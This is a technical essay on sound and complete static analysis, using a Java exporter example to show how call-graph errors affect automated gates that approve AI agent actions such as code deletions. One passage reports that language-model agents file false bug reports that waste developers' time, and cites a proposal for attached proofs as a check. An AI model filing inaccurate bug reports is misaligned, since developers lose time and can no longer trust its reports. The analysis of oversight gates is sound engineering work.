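# Soundness and completeness when static analysis feeds automated safety decisions

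## What static analysis reports, and what sound and complete mean

Static analysis uses a program's code to compute facts about what the program can do, without running it. Compilers use it to make programs faster, and programmers use it to look for errors before the software ships. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) explains that a test can reveal an error but cannot show that no errors remain, whereas an analysis with the right kind of approximation can check every possible execution and so give a guarantee. Makers of safety-critical embedded systems depend on such guarantees. Adoption elsewhere has been uneven, and *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, 2025) reports that many companies still rely on shallow checks of the code's syntax.

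The results can also feed directly into an automated decision. A gate is a check that allows, refuses or escalates an action before it takes effect. A gate for code changes may have little evidence besides a static analysis. If the analysis leaves out something the program does, or includes something the program can never do, the gate may act on the mistake without human review.

### A class with no visible callers

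A small Java program can show both kinds of mistake. It has an interface, `Exporter`, and three classes that implement it. An interface lists the methods that the classes implementing it must provide, and `Exporter` lists only one, `run`.

```java
interface Exporter { void run(); }

class PdfExporter implements Exporter { public void run() { /* ... */ } }
class CsvExporter implements Exporter { public void run() { /* ... */ } }
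class XmlExporter implements Exporter { public void run() { /* ... */ } }

class Main {
    public static void main(String[] args) throws Exception {
        Exporter first = new PdfExporter();
        first.run();                              // site 1

        String name = readConfig("exporter");     // always "CsvExporter"
        Exporter second =
            (Exporter) Class.forName(name).newInstance();
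        second.run();                             // site 2
    }
}
```

At site 1, the program creates a `PdfExporter` and calls `run` on it. At site 2, it reads a class name from a configuration file, loads that class and creates an object from it. It then casts the object to `Exporter` (treats it as an `Exporter`, or raises an error if it isn't one) and calls `run`. The file always names `CsvExporter`.

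Now suppose an AI agent cleaning up the code asks to delete `CsvExporter`. No code outside the class mentions it. If the gate approves the deletion, the program will still compile, but it will crash on its next run when it tries to load the deleted class.

The gate bases its decision on a call graph, a map of which functions can call which. Each link from a caller to a callee is an edge. Dynamic dispatch and reflection make the edges here hard to determine from the code. Both sites use dynamic dispatch. The code refers only to `Exporter`'s `run` method, and the object's type determines at run time which version executes. Site 2 also uses reflection, in which a program loads classes or calls methods by names held in data.

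Leaving aside constructors and library calls, the program has two true edges, one from site 1 to `PdfExporter.run` and one from site 2 to `CsvExporter.run`. Nothing calls `XmlExporter.run`, so the agent could have deleted that class without harm.

"True" needs a definition, and Helm, Keidel and colleagues, in *Total Recall*, supply one. Fix a program *p* and a set *E* of entry points, the places where execution can start. The real call graph is then

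G = { caller → callee : some execution of *p* from an entry point in *E* makes this call }.

Which edges belong in the graph depends on both the entry points and the possible inputs. A unit test that calls `XmlExporter.run` directly adds no edge to the graph that starts from `main`. If a customer could edit the configuration file, G would gain an edge from site 2 to every exporter the customer might name. The edge from site 2 to `XmlExporter.run` is false only because of how people deploy this program, so it can't be ruled out from the Java code alone.

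### Too many edges and too few

Write S for the graph that a static analysis reports. S is an over-approximation of G if it contains every real edge and possibly some impossible ones, G ⊆ S. It is an under-approximation if it contains only real edges and possibly not all of them, S ⊆ G. Two ratios measure how far S falls short in either direction:

- recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|, the share of real edges that the analysis reports;
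- precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|, the share of reported edges that are real.

The table gives four graphs that an analysis might produce for the Exporter program. The gate in the last column blocks deletion of a class if S shows any caller for it.

| How the analysis treats the two sites | Edges in S | Recall | Precision | Request to delete `CsvExporter` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact at site 1, skips site 2 | 1→Pdf | 1/2 | 1/1 | allowed |
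| All three classes at site 1, skips site 2 | 1→Pdf, 1→Csv, 1→Xml | 1/2 | 1/3 | refused |
| All three classes at both sites | all six | 2/2 | 2/6 | refused |
| Exact at both sites | 1→Pdf, 2→Csv | 2/2 | 2/2 | refused |

An analysis that is exact at site 1 and skips site 2 has perfect precision, but it lets the gate approve a deletion that breaks the program. An analysis that lists all three classes at both sites misses no real edge, but the gate will then block the deletion of `XmlExporter`, which is dead code.

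The graph with all three classes at site 1 and nothing at site 2 has both a false edge and a missing edge. In the terminology of *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018), an imprecise analysis is "not necessarily sound".

The gate still refuses the request, but only because the false edge from site 1 happens to make up for the missing edge from site 2. If an engineer then improves the analysis of site 1 so that it lists only `PdfExporter`, precision rises from a third to one, and the gate starts allowing the deletion. *Unimocg* (Helm, Roth and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in a benchmark of small annotated test programs, where some cruder algorithms passed tests because they were imprecise, without really supporting the language feature under test.

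Any run of the program gives an under-approximation, because whatever happens in a run can happen. *Checkification* (2025) uses this to test the analyser by running the program from some of its possible starting states and checking that everything observed lies inside the supposed over-approximation. One run of the Exporter program would record the edge from site 2 to `CsvExporter.run`, showing that any graph without that edge is not an over-approximation. The test cannot show that an edge in the graph is spurious, since an edge that never appears in the runs may still be real.

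### Why no analysis is exact for every program

An exact analysis would have S = G for every program, and no such analysis can exist. The general result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as "returns the square of its input". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

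The proof uses the halting problem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A course page from DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, shows why with a two-line program. Suppose a function `does_halt` always gave the right answer, and a program `main` keeps looping for as long as `does_halt(main)` returns true. If `does_halt(main)` returns true, `main` loops forever, and if it returns false, `main` stops at once. Either answer is wrong, so `does_halt` cannot exist.

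Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, and a call edge is a fact about how it runs. The same argument carries over with hardly a change. Take any program `a` and input `i`, and build this function around them:

```java
void t() {
    a(i);
    new CsvExporter().run();
}
```

`t` calls `CsvExporter.run` exactly when `a` halts on `i`. An exact call-graph analysis could determine, without running `t`, whether the edge from `t` to `CsvExporter.run` is real. This would solve the halting problem for any `a` and `i`, which is impossible.

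The result rules out a single method that is right about all programs, but it still allows exact answers about many particular ones. At site 1, two adjacent lines are enough to give an exact answer. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* lists four properties that a verification method cannot have together, except in principle for programs with finite memory: its results are truthful, it needs no human help, it can prove every true result, and it always finishes. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland add that an analyser that never finishes only confuses its users, so tool makers tend to accept false alarms, missed errors or both.

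Either error is easy to avoid on its own. A call graph with an edge from every call site to every method misses no real edges, and a call graph with no edges contains no false ones. Meyer makes the same point in *Soundness and Completeness* with the example of a bank that could stop all card fraud by rejecting every transaction. It is harder to keep one error at zero while keeping the other small enough for the result to be useful.

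An analysis of the code alone cannot find the name `CsvExporter`, which sits in a file outside the code, so undecidability does not explain the missing edge at site 2. The analysis could still assume that site 2 might call any exporter. A missing edge may therefore be an engineering decision. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015) says that tool builders know how to make such assumptions but often decline to, because the results would become too large or too vague to use.

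### How "sound" and "complete" change places

Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, trace the word "sound" to mathematical logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments. In bug detection, they write, it means the ability to detect all errors of a certain class. But *SmartTrack* (2019), a paper on detecting data races, calls an analysis sound if every race it reports is real, that is, if it raises no false alarms. (A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it.)

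Both uses follow from one definition. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, puts it this way, for an analysis that may claim some property P of a program:

- sound: if the analysis claims P, then P is true;
- complete: if P is true, then the analysis claims P.

Whether an analysis is sound or complete depends on the claim P that its output is taken to make. For a verifier, P is "this program is safe", and soundness means that every program it certifies is safe. Equivalently, it never certifies an unsafe program. If a bug hunter treats every refusal to certify as an alarm, then every program with a bug raises an alarm, which is completeness for the claim "this program has a bug". The same tool, with the same output, is therefore both a sound verifier and a complete bug finder. If it fails to certify a safe program, it is an incomplete verifier and an unsound bug finder, because the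 alarm is false.

The reversal depends on the user choosing to treat a missing certificate as an alarm. Smaragdakis says that an analysis's claim is often "only in the mind of its user".

Meyer illustrates the confusion with an example close to the agent's request, in which an analysis reports that some live code is dead. Meyer calls this mistake incompleteness in a style checker that warns programmers about dead code, because the tool has reported a fault that is not there. The same mistake is unsoundness in a compiler that deletes dead code, because the compiler removes code that the program needs.

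Usage has not settled since. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms to Predict Short Races* (Zhang, 2026) still uses "sound" in the bug finder's sense, but applies it to a whole run. The paper covers "happens-before" races, which a detector finds by checking which events in a recorded run had to precede which others. If a run contains such a race, then a real race exists in that run or in a valid reordering of it, but not every happens-before race in the run is itself real. This guarantee is weaker than *SmartTrack*'s, which covers each report.

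### The convention from here on

From here on, "sound" and "complete" have the verifier's sense and describe an analysis of program behaviour. An analysis is sound if it covers every behaviour the program can have, and complete if it reports only behaviour the program can have. For call graphs, sound means G ⊆ S (a recall of one), and complete means S ⊆ G (a precision of one).

This convention agrees with Smaragdakis's definition once it is clear what the analysis claims. Someone who uses a call graph to delete code relies on its missing edges, taking the lack of an edge to `CsvExporter.run` to mean that nothing can call it. The graph is sound if every missing edge represents a call that cannot happen. Monniaux's *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (2022) also fits this convention. It defines a sound analysis as one that never claims to establish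 a property that fails to hold, and a complete analysis as one that can infer certain properties whenever they hold. Under this convention, the missing edge at site 2 is unsoundness whether the graph feeds a style checker or a compiler. The gate's own mistakes are instead called missed dangers when it allows a harmful action and false alarms when it stops a harmless one.

Practical tools are not strictly sound. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program analysis without some deliberately unsound choice, and they coined "soundy" for tools that handle most of a language soundly but leave out a few features that experts know about. The *Unimocg* paper states that none of the call-graph algorithms it compares is sound in the mathematical sense, and it uses "soundness" to mean having fewer missing edges. "Recall" is a better word for that, because a tool can have more or less of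 it.

It is possible to prove useful theorems about an analysis that is neither sound nor complete. RacerD, a race detector used at Facebook, can miss races and report false ones, but Facebook's developers have fixed more than 2,500 races that it found. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) proves that an idealised version of RacerD never reports a false race, provided that programs contain no recursion and that every branch of a conditional can be taken. This idealised version computes an under-approximation of an over-approximation. It ignores the conditions on branches, which adds behaviour to the program, and then reports only races that are real in the enlarged program.

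Soundy tools reverse the order, first dropping the behaviour that involves a difficult feature such as reflection and then over-approximating what is left. A call graph that lists all three exporters at site 1 and nothing at site 2 is such a result, and its maker could fairly describe it as sound apart from reflection. That description would be reassuring for most of the program, but it guarantees nothing about `CsvExporter`, whose only caller uses reflection.

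## Deciding which error each safety decision can tolerate

If the call graph lacks a real edge, the request to delete `CsvExporter` could remove code that is still in use. A false edge does much less harm, since it only keeps dead code in place.

For other decisions, a false edge does more harm than a missing one. Suppose a company automatically closes a developer's account if the developer's code has certainly sent a secret, such as a customer list, to an outside server. If the rule acts on a false edge in the graph, the company locks out an innocent developer, whereas if a real edge is missing, the rule does nothing and the security team can still find the leak some other way.

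### May facts and must facts

A may fact might hold on some run of the program, as far as the analysis can determine, while a must fact is certain. Smaragdakis explains that a list of results can carry either meaning. A may-analysis is meant to list everything that can happen, so it should over-approximate, whereas a must-analysis is meant to list only what is real, so it should under-approximate.

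A good may-analysis of the Exporter program would report four edges, one from site 1 to `PdfExporter.run` and one from site 2 to each of the three exporters. A must-analysis would report only the edge from site 1. The real graph includes that edge and has no edges beyond the four.

A gate that has both graphs can give three answers. It can refuse to delete `PdfExporter`, which certainly has a caller, and approve deleting a class that has no caller even in the may graph. For `CsvExporter` and `XmlExporter` the answer is "unknown", and whether the gate should then refuse or ask a person depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Godefroid (2013), in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, argues for models with these three values. They can disprove properties as well as prove them, with the same amount of computation as a conventional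 over-approximation.

A must edge gives the gate certainty that some run makes the call, but other runs may skip it. The account rule requires certainty that the code has already sent the secret. Static analysis can establish this only if every run of the code sends the secret and a log shows that the code ran. Otherwise the company needs a record of the sending itself.

### A rule with a negation in it

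Many safety rules need both kinds of fact at once. Take a gate that blocks a change if secret data can reach the network and no check guards the path. Write P for the set of paths by which secret data really can reach the network, and C for the set of paths that a check really guards. The dangerous paths are P \ C, those in P but not in C. The gate has only approximations of these sets. With a plus sign for an over-approximation and a minus sign for an under-approximation,

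P⁻ \ C⁺ ⊆ P \ C ⊆ P⁺ \ C⁻.

The set on the right contains every dangerous path, so it suits a gate that must miss no danger. Such a gate should count every possible path but only guards that are certain to exist, because counting a nonexistent guard can remove a real alarm, while counting a nonexistent path can add a false one. The set on the left contains only dangerous paths, so it suits a rule that punishes someone.

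To see what goes wrong with a single kind of fact, suppose `CsvExporter.run` sends the customer list to an outside server and the other exporters write local files. Some versions of the program call `policy.check()` just before the export. In the class `StrictPolicy`, this check stops the program unless the user has permission, and in `OpenPolicy` it does nothing. A configuration file selects the class, and the analysis cannot tell which one. The table shows what the gate does with four versions of the program.

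| Version of the program | Dangerous? | May facts for both parts | Must facts for both parts | May path, must guard | Must path, may guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File names `PdfExporter`; no check | no | blocks (wrong) | allows | blocks (wrong) | allows |
| File names `CsvExporter`; no check | yes | blocks | allows (wrong) | blocks | allows (wrong) |
| Code names `CsvExporter`; file names `OpenPolicy` | yes | allows (wrong) | blocks | blocks | allows (wrong) |
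| Code names `CsvExporter`; file names `StrictPolicy` | no | allows | blocks (wrong) | blocks (wrong) | allows |

The gate raises one false alarm and misses one danger if it uses may facts for both paths and guards, or must facts for both. With may paths and must guards, it catches both dangers but raises two false alarms. With must paths and may guards, it raises no false alarms but misses both dangers.

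A gate can use one over-approximate graph to determine both whether any route leads from the secret to the network and whether every such route passes through the check. In the version with `OpenPolicy`, the graph shows that either policy might run, so one route avoids the real check and the gate blocks the change. This works only if the graph has every real edge. If the analysis misses the edge to `OpenPolicy` because the program loads that class by reflection, all the remaining routes pass through `StrictPolicy`, and the check appears to be guaranteed even though the program can skip it.

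Real code may also use different checks on different paths. *A Security Policy Oracle*, by Srivastava, Bond and colleagues, describes a method in Java's standard library that connects a program to a network address. Sun's version makes one permission check if the address belongs to a group of receivers, and two different checks if it does not. No single check lies on every path, so a rule that requires one would raise a false alarm on this correct code. Harmony, a rival version of the library, omitted one of the two checks for ordinary addresses, which was a real security hole.

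The list of checks that must happen was empty for both versions, so they differed only in their lists of checks that may happen. By comparing both kinds of list across three versions of the library, Srivastava and colleagues found 20 new vulnerabilities with only three false positives. Their analysis does not confirm that a check examines the same address the program then connects to, so it can count a check that protects nothing and miss a vulnerability.

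### Sound verification

Tool builders disagree about which error to avoid, and the strictest accept no missed errors. Their main method is abstract interpretation, a theory for building analyses that over-approximate by design. The analyser works through the program using descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. For example, "x is between 0 and 10" stands for every number in that range. Each step must produce a description that covers every real result, so if the descriptions exclude an error, it cannot occur in any run.

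How many false alarms this produces depends on what the descriptions can express. Consider a program that sets `B` to record whether `X` is zero, and later divides by `X` only if `B` is false. An analyser that describes `X` and `B` separately loses the connection between them, so it must warn about a division by zero. Astrée, an analyser for C programs, tracks the connection and gives no warning.

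École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003, Astrée automatically proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, such as divisions by zero and out-of-bounds array indexes. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on a PC.

Critics can reply that few programs resemble flight control software. Astrée handles C programs without dynamic memory allocation or recursion, and its makers added special descriptions for the digital filters that control software uses. Large programs also require high precision. École Normale Supérieure points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave 1,000 doubtful cases in a program with 100,000 operations. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas give Airbus's view that even the small initial number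 of false alarms must be reduced to zero.

That takes sustained work on one kind of program. *INS*, a project page from the French national research agency (ANR), describes a successor, AstréeA, for avionics software that runs several processes at once. After four years, the prototype could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines but still raised many alarms.

For more ordinary software, an analysis can keep its guarantee by giving no answer for parts of the program. Smaragdakis's "defensive analysis" of Java lists the possible values of a variable only when the list is guaranteed to be complete. It did so for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs. For the rest it returns an empty set, which means "could be anything". A gate that uses such an analysis must interpret the empty set the same way. If the gate took an empty set at site 2 to mean "calls nothing", it would approve the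 deletion of `CsvExporter`.

Sound verification suits decisions that grant permission because something cannot happen, such as deleting a class or giving a program access to secret data. In code with many unknowns, the gate will often have to withhold that permission. Annotations from programmers can help. Xie and colleagues expected most sound tools to rely on them, since a small hint can turn an undecidable problem into one a computer can solve quickly. An annotation saying that site 2 loads only `CsvExporter` would make the Exporter graph exact, as long as the annotation stayed true.

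### Bug finding without guarantees

Xie and colleagues also argue that soundness can't be judged good or bad in general. They weigh the errors a tool misses, the computing it needs, and the time it takes from its users against each other. A tool that misses some bugs can be the better choice if it is fast and gives few false alarms. The designers of C and C++ made a similar trade-off when they deliberately chose unsound type systems, because fully sound ones seemed slow and awkward to use. No widely used language aimed for a sound type system until Java in the mid-1990s.

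The history of the race detector RacerD supports this view. Gorogiannis and colleagues describe two attempts to make it miss fewer races. One tracked references that escape from the part of the program that declares them, and the other looked for different expressions that refer to the same memory. Although both were steps towards soundness, they raised so many false alarms that they would have made the tool worse for its users, and neither went into production.

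But this argument is about tools that advise people. A programmer who gets no warning is no worse off than without the tool, and can still rely on tests and colleagues to find the bug. A gate that treats the lack of a warning as permission can allow an action because the tool missed a bug. Bug finders without guarantees therefore suit code review and the choice of what to test next. A gate can also use their warnings as extra reasons to stop an action, as long as it never treats the lack of a warning as a reason to allow one. The three-cost model leads to much the same division, because Xie and colleagues expected users to accept the drawbacks of soundness where one missed bug could be catastrophic.

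### Soundness with declared exceptions

The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* defends soundy tools, provided that their makers declare which language features the analysis leaves out. One of its reasons is that many users do well without full soundness. Programmers, for example, rely on unsound tools to navigate code, and even on automated refactoring tools that can occasionally change what a program does.

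The exceptions can be large. For Java, *In Defense of Soundiness* lists reflection, which can hide much of a program from the analysis, and calls to code in other languages, whose effects the analysis can miss. For JavaScript, it lists `eval`, which runs a string of text as code, and acknowledges that "sound apart from `eval`" means little if nearly every large program uses `eval`. It also reports that asking experts turned up no reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use features such as pointer arithmetic and unsafe type casts. It calls for papers to report how much their omissions matter, for instance by comparing an analysis with what programs do when they run.

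The manifesto counts security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. This is plausible for a scan that looks for accidental mistakes, but much less convincing for a gate, because an attacker who knows the cases the analysis doesn't handle soundly can write code that uses them. The comparison with refactoring has a similar weakness, because a programmer can review and undo a refactoring tool's change, while an agent's deletion may take effect before anyone sees it.

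Software can still check whether a program and its libraries use any of the features listed as exceptions. If they use none, the gate can rely on a missing edge as it would in a sound graph. If they contain a call to `Class.forName`, as the Exporter program does, the gate can treat "no callers" as "unknown" for every class that the call might load. Used this way, a soundy analysis suits deletions in code without those features, and easily reversed changes elsewhere.

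### Reporting only real bugs

The opposite guarantee is that every reported bug is real. Peter O'Hearn gave it a formal basis in 2020 with incorrectness logic, which reverses a much older logic by Tony Hoare. Both describe a piece of code *c* with a condition P that holds before it runs and a condition Q for the result. If post(*c*, P) is the set of states in which *c* can finish after starting in a state that satisfies P, the two kinds of statement mean:

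- Hoare: {P} *c* {Q} holds if post(*c*, P) ⊆ Q;
- O'Hearn: [P] *c* [Q] holds if Q ⊆ post(*c*, P).

In Hoare's logic, the postcondition Q must cover every result, while in O'Hearn's it may contain only results that can occur. Bruni and Gori's lectures on the two logics, *Program analysis* (2024), use the code "if *x* is even, set *y* to 42", starting from *y* = 0. In O'Hearn's logic, the postcondition "*y* = 42" is wrong because it includes the state *x* = 1, *y* = 42, which no run reaches. The postcondition "*y* = 42 and *x* is even" is right in O'Hearn's logic but would be wrong in Hoare's, because a run with an odd *x* ends with *y* = 0.

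This reversal lets an analysis skip paths, because proving that a bug exists requires only the path that leads to it, while proving correctness requires covering all of them. *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a keynote talk, reports that Pulse, an analyser for C++, ran 2.75 times faster and still found 97% of the issues when its limit on alternative cases was 20 instead of 50.

*The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) derives a version of this logic from a general logic for abstract interpretation by reversing the direction of inclusion. *Type-Based Incorrectness Reasoning* (2025) applies the same reversal to type systems.

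An error in a function may not justify an alarm if no caller ever triggers it. For example, a function that writes to whatever address its caller supplies will crash if the address is null, but perhaps no caller ever supplies a null address. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*. For most kinds of error, their analyser, Pulse-X, reports only those that do not depend on the caller. They prove that if a function in a complete program has such an error, either nothing ever calls the function or some run reaches the error. Pulse-X found 15 new bugs in the encryption library OpenSSL, all since fixed. It also raised some false alarms, because real programs call unknown code that the theory does not describe.

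The true-positives theorem for RacerD offers a similar guarantee for data races. It covers two pieces of code that reach the same field through the same chain of references, where at least one of them writes to the field. If neither piece changes a reference along the chain, and at most one holds the lock, some parallel run has a race. The proof constructs that run by running a piece without the lock to just before its access, then running the other piece up to its own access. The second piece can always get there because the first is not holding the lock.

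This theorem does not hold for the RacerD that Facebook uses. Gorogiannis and colleagues built a version closer to the theorem, RacerDX, and compared the two on six open-source projects. RacerDX made 10% to 57% fewer reports, excluding one project with only two reports. All the dropped reports in a sample were real races, so the stricter conditions that make the proof possible also make the tool miss some real bugs.

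This can be a good trade for a decision that does harm if it is based on a false claim, such as automatically reverting a colleague's change. It may also help with reports from AI agents. In *Mizzle*, Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) note that false bug reports from language models now waste a lot of developers' time. They propose requiring agents to attach a proof in an incorrectness logic to each report, so that a proof checker can confirm the bug.

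In tests by Moine and colleagues on programs with known bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 produced a valid proof of a bug in every run. The average cost was $0.43 for a data race and $0.71 for a data structure that gives wrong results when several threads use it. The agent was told that each program had a bug, but not where. Moine and colleagues also ran an agent on Saturn, an existing library of data structures for use by several threads, and it found and proved two previously unknown bugs. One appeared in only about 1 in 20,000 runs of a script written to trigger it. The proofs rely on a simplified model of how OCaml uses memory, so they can't cover bugs that arise only from the finer details of memory.

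A gate could require a proof of this kind before an agent reverts code because of a bug. Such a proof can't justify deleting `CsvExporter`, because the agent would have to show that no run calls the class, and an incorrectness logic can only show that some run does.

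## Resolving dynamic dispatch: how many possible calls to include

When an analysis reaches `second.run()` in the Exporter program, it has to decide which of the three `run` methods to list as possible targets. Karakaya (2025), in *Scalable Data-Flow Analysis through Sparsification and Precise Call Graphs*, gives the rules that call-graph algorithms share:

1. Every entry point is reachable.
2. If a reachable method contains a call, the graph gets an edge from that call to each method the algorithm picks as a possible target.
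3. Every method at the end of an edge is reachable.

The analysis repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new. The algorithms differ in how they pick call targets, so whether the gate protects `CsvExporter` depends on which algorithm is used.

### From declared types to the flow of objects

Class-hierarchy analysis (CHA), which Dean, Grove and Chambers published in 1995, uses only the declared type of the variable and the program's inheritance tree. Both `first` and `second` are declared as `Exporter`, so CHA adds an edge from each call site to the `run` method of every class that implements `Exporter`. This gives three edges at each site and six in all, for a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1.

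Rapid type analysis (RTA), from a 1996 paper by Bacon and Sweeney on C++, starts with the same candidates but keeps only the classes that the program instantiates. A common version collects the `new` expressions in reachable methods. Newly reached methods may contain more of them, so it revisits earlier calls to add targets. If RTA ignores objects created by reflection, it links both sites to `PdfExporter.run`, because `PdfExporter` is the only exporter with a `new` expression. The edge from site 1 is real, but the edge from site 2 is false and the edge from site 2 to `CsvExporter.run` is missing, so precision and recall are both 1/2.

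0-CFA, which goes back to Shivers's 1988 work on the language Scheme, follows objects from the place where the program creates them to the variables that can hold them. ("CFA" stands for control-flow analysis, and the zero means that it uses no information about who called a method.) Write pts(x) for the set of objects that the variable x may refer to. The main rules are:

- `x = new C()` adds an object of class C to pts(x);
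- `x = y` requires pts(y) ⊆ pts(x);
- `x.m(y)` adds an edge to the version of `m` that each object in pts(x) would run, and requires pts(y) ⊆ pts(p), where p is that version's parameter.

Returned objects flow back to the caller in the same way. A new edge can carry objects into another method, where they may produce further edges, so the analysis applies the rules until no set grows. In the Exporter program, pts(first) contains one `PdfExporter`, and pts(second) is empty when the analysis ignores reflection. 0-CFA then reports the edge at site 1 and no target at site 2, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

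| Algorithm | Edges | Precision | Recall | Delete `CsvExporter` (live) | Delete `XmlExporter` (dead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHA | all six | 1/3 | 1 | refused | refused (false alarm) |
| RTA | 1→Pdf, 2→Pdf | 1/2 | 1/2 | allowed (missed danger) | allowed |
| 0-CFA | 1→Pdf | 1 | 1/2 | allowed (missed danger) | allowed |

CHA, the crudest algorithm, is the only one that protects `CsvExporter`, but it also leaves `XmlExporter` in the code. It gets site 2 right because the cast guarantees that the object is an `Exporter` by the time the program calls `run`, whatever class the configuration file names. CHA needs no other information about the object, so it does not matter that reflection created it. This protection requires the analysis to have the code of every exporter, and it would disappear if the program used reflection to call `run` as well as to create the object.

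0-CFA's error is at least detectable, because a reachable call with no targets suggests that the analysis has lost track of an object. A gate should treat such a call as "unknown", as it should the empty sets in Smaragdakis's defensive analysis. RTA's error is harder to detect because its false edge to `PdfExporter.run` makes site 2 look resolved.

The differences are larger in real programs. Helm and colleagues compared static graphs with recorded runs of Batik, a library for SVG images. With the OPAL analysis framework, precision (the share of edges that the runs confirmed) was 0.9% for CHA, 9.1% for RTA and 21.6% for 0-CFA, while recall fell from 93% to 58%. The precision figures are lower bounds because runs can miss real edges. Still, a CHA graph of Batik has five million edges, and a gate that counts all of them will block many harmless deletions.

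### When the tools depart from the theory

In theory, CHA's call graph contains RTA's, which contains 0-CFA's, as is the case for the Exporter program. Zhong, Wold and Windmann (2026), in *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth*, tested this kind of ordering in four Java frameworks and found that it often does not hold, so choosing CHA may not be enough to avoid missing edges.

One of their examples is a short program that stores a lambda, a small unnamed function, in a variable and then calls it, and the lambda calls a method named `doSomething`. Java's compiled code contains no direct call to the lambda's body, which is linked at run time through an instruction called `invokedynamic`. The framework WALA models that step, so its RTA finds the call to `doSomething`. Soot, another framework, by default links the instruction to a generic placeholder, so even its CHA finds no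 call to `doSomething`. A gate that used Soot's graph could approve deleting `doSomething`, even though it runs every time the program does.

Tools can also produce different call graphs using algorithms with the same name. Helm and colleagues analysed a program that loads the XML library Xerces through a class name in a system property, much as site 2 uses a configuration file. One framework's RTA found none of the library's core methods, while another's found all the core methods that ran. All three 0-CFA implementations produced empty graphs for the core.

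*Context-Sensitive Pointer Analysis for ArkTS* (2026), on a language for mobile apps, reports a similar reversal. Its analysis, which follows objects as 0-CFA does, found 34.2% more call edges than RTA and 7.1% fewer than CHA. A correct RTA should have found every call edge that this analysis found, so the RTA implementation was probably missing calls. Someone choosing an algorithm for a gate therefore needs to test the implementation on the language features the program uses.

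### What context sensitivity adds

0-CFA keeps one set of objects for each variable, however many places call the method that contains it. This can mix up objects that never meet. Suppose a program passes exporters through a method that prints them:

```java
static Exporter show(Exporter e) {
    System.out.println(e);
    return e;
}

Exporter a = show(new PdfExporter());
a.run();                                  // always PdfExporter
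Exporter b = show(new XmlExporter());
b.run();                                  // always XmlExporter
```

0-CFA puts both objects into pts(e), and both flow back to `a` and to `b`. This produces four edges to `run` methods, two of them false. A context-sensitive analysis keeps a separate set for each variable in each calling context. In 1-CFA the context is the call site, so `e` has one set for each call to `show`, and both false edges disappear.

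If `show` passed `e` on to a second helper and returned the result, the objects would mix again there, because both would arrive from the same line in `show`. 2-CFA separates them by remembering the last two calls. Recursion can make call chains endlessly long, so an analysis has to limit the length it remembers to some k. The number of contexts can grow quickly with k. If every method has ten call sites, a method can have ten contexts at k = 1 and a hundred at k = 2. Other designs use the object a method is called on as the context, or track contexts only for methods where they are likely to help.

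More context does not help with `CsvExporter`, because it divides the objects the analysis has already found into smaller sets, and the analysis never found the object at site 2.

### Precision, time and Android taint analysis

Context sensitivity makes a call graph slower to build, but a smaller graph can speed up the analysis that uses it. *Pick Your Call Graphs Well* (Karakaya, Muthuraman and Bodden, 2025) measured both effects for taint analysis, which tracks where sensitive data flows. The user marks some methods as sources, such as one that reads a phone's contacts, and others as sinks, such as one that sends a message. The tool reports a leak if data from a source can reach a sink. A false call edge can cause a false alarm if it makes the tool track data through a method that never handles that data.

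The experiment ran the Android tool FlowDroid with 31 call graphs on 39 malware apps whose leaks experts had documented, and timed eight of the graphs on 20 popular Google Play apps. The table shows six of the graphs, and Karakaya's dissertation gives the detailed figures. Variable type analysis (VTA) tracks which classes can reach each variable, and SPARK is a context-insensitive pointer analysis, much like 0-CFA.

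| Call graph | Edges, relative to CHA | Real leaks reported | False alarms | Precision of leak reports | Average time, Play Store apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHA | 100% | 43 | 10 | 0.81 | 3,410 s |
| RTA | 55% | 42 | 10 | 0.81 | 4,682 s |
| VTA | 28% | 42 | 10 | 0.81 | 7,203 s |
| SPARK | 14% | 42 | 10 | 0.81 | 4,420 s |
| Context from one object, selected methods | 7.5% | 43 | 8 | 0.84 | 2,116 s |
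| Context from two calls, selected methods | 7.5% | 45 | 8 | 0.85 | 2,106 s |

Switching from CHA to the most precise call graph removed more than 90% of the edges but only two false alarms. Most of the extra edges evidently were not on a path that produced a report, so a taint analysis's false alarms may not fall in proportion to its false edges. Recall stayed near 0.2 with every graph, which means FlowDroid missed about four in five of the documented leaks.

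The effect on running time was larger. FlowDroid's work grows in proportion to the number of edges it follows, so it finished sooner on the small context-sensitive graphs, even though they took effort to build. Average memory use fell from 152 GB with CHA to 48 GB with the most precise graph. But RTA, VTA and SPARK were all slower overall than CHA, which is very quick to build. Karakaya and colleagues conclude that using more precise graphs saves time up to a point, after which building them takes more time than it saves.

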